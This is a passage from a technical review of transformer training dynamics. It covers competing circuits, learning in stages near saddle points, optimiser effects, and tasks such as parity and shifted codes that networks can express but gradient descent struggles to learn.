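where c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. At first c₁ is 1/2. It falls as the MLP memorises, which slows both equations down. If the MLP finishes first, the network never learns to copy.

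Without any memorisation, and with β starting at a small value β₀, copying would take a time of about

N√(2π)e^(−β₀)

For N = 100, this time is 227 if β₀ is 0.1 and 277 if it is −0.1. The network learns to copy if this time is shorter than the time the MLP needs to memorise, which the researchers measured to be proportional to about K^0.7. The number of items K at which copying takes over should then grow as N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. That number is about a third higher when β₀ is −0.1 than when it is 0.1.

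Near the threshold, the seed therefore determines the outcome. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K = 9,666, and most either learned to copy fairly early or never learned to. Limited capacity cannot explain the threshold here, because the MLP could memorise up to 50,000 items given enough time, but Nguyen and Reddy accept that capacity may matter in other networks.

A small regularity in the data also helped networks learn to copy. If the labels in a prompt are random, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the more common one. This pushes w in the positive direction, from which copying can develop. When every prompt had equal numbers of the two labels, many more networks failed to learn to copy.

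Copying later faded if weight decay was stronger in attention than in the MLP. After copying has developed, w follows

we^w = c₃/λ

where λ is the strength of the decay and c₃ measures how much the MLP still has to memorise. With λ = 0.001, w falls from 5.2 to 0.57 as c₃ drops from 1 to 0.001. This part of the explanation is close to the posterior one, because weight decay acts as a prior against a circuit that no longer reduces the loss. The speeds of the two circuits determine whether copying appears in the first place.

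Assuming independent circuits suits a network whose MLP can memorise on its own, but not the network in which both strategies used the same second layer. Other networks do keep their mechanisms separate. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer several interleaved number sequences, with a label marking each return to an earlier one. Predicting the first value after a return requires the label, while the network can infer later values from the numbers it has already seen. The network learned to predict the second value well before the first, and they found completely distinct circuits for the two. They also found a gap between the first and second words of a translation task in saved versions of the language model OLMo.

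### From saddle to saddle

These cases explain how one circuit affects another, but not why the simpler one so often comes first. Linear networks offer a general reason. Take two copies of the two-weight network, one with a target of 3 and the other with a target of 1, and train them as a single network. If the weights in each copy are equal, their product p follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

where s is the target. As long as p is small, it grows in proportion to e^(2st), so the wait is roughly inversely proportional to s. Starting both products at one millionth gives:

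| Time | First product (target 3) | Second product (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss hardly changes between times 3 and 5 because the network is near a saddle point, where it has learned the first component but the weights for the second are still almost zero. Training starts near an earlier saddle, where the network has learned nothing, then moves to this one and ends at the minimum, where it has learned both components. More components mean more saddles, and each stage of training adds one component.

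Attention can learn in the same way. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes simplified attention without the softmax, in which every subset of the d components has its own set of points where the gradient is zero. Training adds the components from strongest to weakest, and may appear to have converged before it reaches the weak ones. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention that starts from very small weights. In the first stage, other weights quickly take on a simple structure, but the query and key matrices stay small because they have almost no gradient yet. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) finds that raising the learning rate of the query and key matrices relative to that of the value and output matrices makes attention more selective.

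A solution can also appear early because the network starts close to it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies sequences from Markov chains and notes that attention is uniform before training. The network therefore starts out close to predicting each symbol from its frequency in the prompt, and only has to lose a tendency to repeat the last symbol.

### When the order of learning matters

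A posterior also moves from simple to complex solutions as data accumulate, as in the switch from a factored to a joint encoding. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the same trade-off to simple shortcuts and complex features. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks used features in the same order as an ideal compressor. The order alone therefore does not distinguish between the two explanations.

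The history of training has no effect on the posterior, but it sometimes changes where gradient descent ends. In the linear example, each component removes only its own part of the error, so the network eventually learns both, and their order does not affect the result. The order matters when the first circuit removes the error that the second would have learned from, or when the two circuits need the same weights for different purposes. Both conditions held for copying and recall, and the parity experiment shows an effect of history in larger language models.

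Changing the optimiser provides another test, because it can remove the stages without changing the data. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied Muon, an optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix about equally large in every direction it affects. In an idealised version of Muon, all components grow at the same speed, and each takes time proportional to √s. In the example above, the component with target 1 would finish before the one with target 3, and the network would not pause at a saddle.

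A linear network with a shared hidden layer was trained to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats. The training data covered 14 of the 49 format combinations, and both ordinary SGD and the idealised Muon fitted these perfectly. The SGD network was also right on the other 35, and its hidden layer used roughly the four dimensions the task requires. The Muon network used many more dimensions and failed on most of the unseen combinations, which suggests that it had learned the 14 cases separately.

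Similarly, a two-layer transformer extended its solution to related but unseen data when trained with SGD but not when trained with Muon. But learning in stages is not always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, each marked with a pixel that indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, classifiers trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer than those trained with Muon. When the pixel was bright, it became the stronger feature, the SGD classifiers learned it first, and the Muon classifiers did better on digits without it.

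## Solutions a transformer can express but training does not find

Every circuit in these competitions formed in at least some runs. Other solutions may never form even though they are expressible, meaning that some weights in the given architecture implement them. A solution is favoured if an idealised procedure such as Bayesian inference ranks it first, and reachable if gradient descent arrives at it from ordinary starting weights in a practical number of steps.

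### A task that separates the three

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied a task in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* in which each input contains a starting item and k lookup tables that rearrange N items. Before applying each of these visible tables, the network must apply a hidden table that is the same in every example. If the starting item is 2, the first hidden table might map 2 to 5, the first visible table 5 to 1, and the second hidden table 1 to 4. The output of the last visible table is the answer.

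The researchers wrote down weights that solve this task exactly in a transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers. The first layer applies one hidden and one visible table, and each later layer doubles the number of steps covered, so five layers are enough for k = 16.

The solution is also easy to identify from data. Five items and four hidden tables allow 120⁴, or about 207 million, possible sets of tables. An ideal learner that initially gave each set the same probability would be almost certain of the right one after only a few dozen examples.

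Wang and colleagues trained a standard transformer with Adam on a mixture of one-, two- and four-step examples, and it learned the four-step task. A second transformer, trained only on four-step examples, did not. The first network's weights would also have fitted the second network's data, so the second network could express a solution that its training did not find.

Partial solutions to this task improve accuracy very little. A network with three of the four hidden tables right and a random fourth is, on average, no more accurate than guessing. The researchers prove that a learner restricted to averages over the data needs either a number of measurements or a level of precision that grows exponentially with k. Gradient descent is roughly such a learner, because each gradient is an average over examples. However, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025)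 cautions that theorems of this kind typically show only that some function in a class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is.

### A code that changes with every sequence

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) reports a failure in the kind of test where transformers had previously matched Bayesian predictions almost exactly. The main task has 16 symbols, numbered 0 to 15. In half the sequences, the output for x is x + c modulo 16, where the shift c changes from sequence to sequence. In the other half, the pairing of inputs with outputs is arbitrary. The network sees 15 pairs one at a time and predicts each output.

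After three pairs that fit a single shift, the ideal predictor assigns 99.5% probability to the sequence being a rotation, and its uncertainty about the next output is 0.06 bits. A predictor that only ruled out the outputs already used would have an uncertainty of 3.7 bits.

Dalal and colleagues trained transformers with three ways of encoding the symbols. One used integers, and another used arbitrary labels that kept their meaning throughout training. The third reassigned the labels in every sequence and listed them in order in a header. The table gives the average difference in uncertainty between the predictions of networks with 2.8 million weights and the ideal predictions.

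| Code | Average error |
|---|---|
| Integers | 0.12 bits |
| Arbitrary labels, fixed throughout training | 0.009 bits |
| New labels in every sequence, with a header | 1.28 bits |

The difference between the first two rows must come from the seeds or the training settings, because a transformer with random starting weights treats any fixed set of labels alike. The third row is over ten times worse than either of the first two.

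The networks with changing labels seem to have ignored rotations altogether. From the task's definition, one can calculate the error of a predictor that only rules out used outputs, averaged over both kinds of sequence. It is close to what Dalal and colleagues measured at four sizes of the task:

| Number of symbols | Measured error | Calculated error if rotations are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 bits | 0.74 bits |
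| 16 | 1.28 bits | 1.28 bits |
| 32 | 1.84 bits | 1.78 bits |
| 64 | 2.30 bits | 2.29 bits |

The better result with 8 symbols need not come from the header. One of the eight rotations, the shift by 0, maps every symbol to itself, which a network can recognise under any labelling. In a network with 25 million weights, replacing the header with a wrong one or deleting it did not change the error.

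If some setting of the network's 2.8 million weights solves the task, a posterior over weights should favour it. A predictor that ignores rotations loses 44.3 bits per sequence. The ideal predictor loses 5 bits on a rotation and 45.3 on an arbitrary pairing, or 25.1 on average. That saves 19.2 bits per sequence, or about 127 million nats over the 9.6 million sequences used in training. The complexity penalty in the free-energy formula is at most half the number of weights times the log of the number of sequences, or about 23 million nats here. The saving therefore far exceeds the penalty, at least when only the formula's two main terms are counted.

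### Parts that training does not join

Suppose the header lists the labels F, B, H and A for the numbers 0 to 3, and the shift is 2. To find the output for B, a network can look up B's number, 1, add 2 to get 3, and convert 3 to its label, A.

Dalal and colleagues trained one network only to convert labels into numbers using the header, and it reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. The networks with fixed labels had learned the arithmetic. But a network trained on the combined operation, from label to shifted label, was right only 18.6% of the time after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The researchers conclude that gradient descent can learn each part but does not combine them.

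The combined operation also has to convert the resulting number back into a label, and the experiments do not test this step separately. The conversion is probably easy, since it only requires attending to the right position in the header. Training a network to output the number instead would show whether the conversion contributes to the failure.

Training may fail because learning to read the header or do the arithmetic doesn't lower the loss unless the network can also do the other. As Agarwal and colleagues argued, updates to attention average out when the code keeps changing, so the network gets no consistent signal for learning the arithmetic until it can translate the labels. Reading the header doesn't help until the network can do the arithmetic.

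Training can take a very long time to learn a solution that needs several parts in place at once. Suppose the parts have equal strength a, starting at 0.1, and the output depends on their product. With three parts, a grows at the rate a² and becomes large after about 10 units of time. With five parts, it grows at the rate a⁴ and takes about 333. This explanation therefore predicts that training will learn such solutions very late rather than never.

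### Size, training time and optimiser

With changing labels, the error barely fell as the networks grew, from 1.20 bits at 25 million weights to 1.19 at 152 million and 1.17 at 316 million. With integers, it was 0.008 bits at 25 million weights and 0.005 at 152 million. Dalal and colleagues also tested the rule y = ax + b modulo 17 with integer tokens, and the error was about 1.1 bits at both 2.8 million and 25 million weights. They did not try longer training or easier early examples for this rule, and they leave open whether a network could learn it with another optimiser.

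Depth may matter more than the number of weights. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each of 16 labels stood for a pair of hidden values. The code changed with every sequence, and the sequences had no header. After 1,024 tokens, the loss of two-layer networks was 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the source's parameters. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs did slightly better, with an excess of 0.124 bits. Eight-layer networks with more training reduced the excess to 0.040 bits, close to the ideal 0.038. A changing code is therefore not always an obstacle, although this task required no arithmetic.

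Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, show that a transformer can learn arithmetic even when the symbols change meaning, if it can avoid translating them into numbers. They gave a four-layer transformer lists of facts such as "ab = c". The letters stood for elements of a group, and their meanings changed in every sequence. The transformer answered new questions almost perfectly, even when it could not copy the answer from the same fact or from the fact with the first two letters swapped.

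The network learned rules about relations between symbols, rather than using waves as in ordinary modular addition. For example, "dc = c" shows that d leaves every element unchanged, so "dp" must equal p. The network also eliminated answers that other facts ruled out. When it had to chain several facts, it was right only about 60% of the time. In the rotation task, each sequence shows only one shift, so such rules hardly help and the network needs the header.

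Too little training is harder to rule out as an explanation. Dalal and colleagues trained the 25-million-weight network for 500,000 steps, and its error with changing labels stayed at 1.28 bits from step 10,000 onwards. But the network also learned slowly with integers in this run. Its error was still 0.097 bits at step 436,000, whereas a network of that size had reached 0.008 in the standard experiment. And with integers but no curriculum, a network spent 80,000 steps on a plateau before it suddenly learned to detect rotations. The plateau with changing labels was more than six times as long, which is strong evidence that the combined solution is hard to reach, but not that training would never reach it.

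The choice of optimiser is the least tested explanation. The paper's experiments used only AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Using a different optimiser, Muon, can change which solution a network learns, so a failure with AdamW does not show that gradient training in general is the cause.

Dalal and colleagues suggest adding a second loss that trains the network to convert labels into numbers while it learns the main task. If this worked, it would also show that the architecture can express the combined solution. Wang and colleagues wrote down weights for their lookup tables, but nobody has yet done so for the combined solution.

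### Functions that depend on every bit

Parity, whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones, is a simpler function that transformers can express but have difficulty learning. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this difficulty to parity's high sensitivity. A function's sensitivity is the average number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output. For strings of n bits, sensitivity is n for parity, about √n for the majority value, and 1 for the value of the first bit.

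When the output depends on every bit, attention spreads over many positions, so each bit has little influence. With 100 bits coded as +1 and −1, flipping one changes their average by only 0.02, but that flip must reverse the output. The network can amplify such small differences with large weights or with LayerNorm, which enlarges very short vectors. But a small change to the weights can make a short vector several times longer, and LayerNorm then amplifies the difference far less.

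Hahn and Rofin prove that, for sufficiently long inputs and wide networks, a tiny random change to the weights of a parity network produces an average squared change in output of about 1 or more. For comparison, a network that always answers 0 has a loss of 1 when the correct outputs are +1 and −1. Parity solutions therefore lie in extremely narrow regions of weight space. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that functions like parity need larger weights and an MLP whose output oscillates, which increases the curvature of the loss.

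In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became sharper as the strings got longer, while those for less sensitive functions hardly changed. On 25-bit strings, the sharpness rose suddenly just as the loss fell to zero. Some networks therefore learned parity at these lengths. The researchers discarded the runs that failed, so the sharpness measurements do not show how often training succeeds.

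A posterior over weights already accounts for how narrow a region is, because a narrow region has little volume. This helps explain why transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fits the data. But with enough data only parity fits, so parity has most of the posterior probability despite its small volume. Hahn and Rofin say their theorems concern the loss landscape, not the training dynamics.

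Kim and Suzuki (2024) address training directly in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. In their version, the answer is the parity of k unknown bits out of d. If k is 8 and d is 16, there are 12,870 possible sets of bits. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so an ideal learner would be almost certain of the right one after 20 examples.

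But a guess with seven of the eight bits right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all inputs, just like an unrelated guess. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever set is correct. Kim and Suzuki prove that when k grows in proportion to d, polynomially many gradient steps in d are not enough to find a random target. Their proof allows tiny errors in the gradient, chosen to be as unhelpful as possible. The result does not cover every use of gradient descent, because neural networks can solve parity efficiently if they can manipulate examples more freely.

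### Rewarding the intermediate steps

Kim and Suzuki then made parity learnable by breaking it into pairs. For eight bits, a one-layer transformer first computes the parity of each of four pairs, then combines the results in two further rounds. It outputs each result and can attend to it later. During training, the loss includes every intermediate parity, and the transformer receives the correct earlier results.

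With bits coded as +1 and −1, the parity of a pair is its product. The network's fixed MLP turns an average of +1 or −1 into +1, and an average of 0 into −1, so attending equally to two bits gives their product. Before training, attention is uniform and the output depends on the square of the average of all the bits. This square contains the product of every pair, but only the product of the correct pair is correlated with the target. The first gradient update therefore shifts attention to that pair, and the researchers prove that this one update is enough to learn any such parity.

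Intermediate steps also reduce sensitivity. If a network keeps a running parity, each new result depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions remained flat even for strings of about 300 bits.

Generating intermediate steps can also change what a network can express. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, Wu and Cao (2026) prove that gradient descent can find their construction, which uses intermediate steps to predict a label by a vote among the K nearest examples. Without those steps, no weights in their one-layer transformer can solve the task for odd K greater than 1, so the result does not separate what training can find from what the network can express.

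The lookup-table task does isolate it because the network answers in a single pass. The first layer learns from one-step examples, and the second then learns from two-step examples to combine the first layer's results. In a simplified transformer with fixed value matrices, Wang and colleagues prove that this works whether the easy examples come first or all the examples are mixed together. When the examples are mixed, a later layer gets almost no gradient until the layer before it has learned its part, so the layers learn in order even though the examples are not ordered.

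### What a reachability term would measure

A reachability term would estimate the probability that training reaches a solution within a given number of steps, for particular starting weights, data and optimiser. The results on parity and lookup tables suggest measuring how much the gradient changes when the hidden target changes. If this change is smaller than the noise in the gradient, the gradient gives almost no information about how to adjust the weights to fit the target.

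Researchers would have to measure this difference at the weights that training passes through. Measurements near a finished solution would show little about how its first part could form, because all the parts are already in place there and each one receives a useful gradient. Hennick and De Baerdemacker propose a correction for accessibility, but it relies on measurements around trained weights, so it cannot be applied to a solution that no run has found.

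In the rotation task, researchers could start networks with a trained header reader, a trained arithmetic circuit, or both, and then train them on changing labels. If networks succeeded with either part alone, the obstacle would be forming the first part, but if they succeeded only with both parts already connected, it would be connecting them.

A posterior cannot supply this term, because the posterior does not depend on the optimiser, the starting weights or the order of the examples. Giving hard-to-reach solutions a low prior probability would not fix this, because a Bayesian learner sets its prior before seeing the data, and the data can change which solutions are reachable, as the easier examples did in the lookup-table task.
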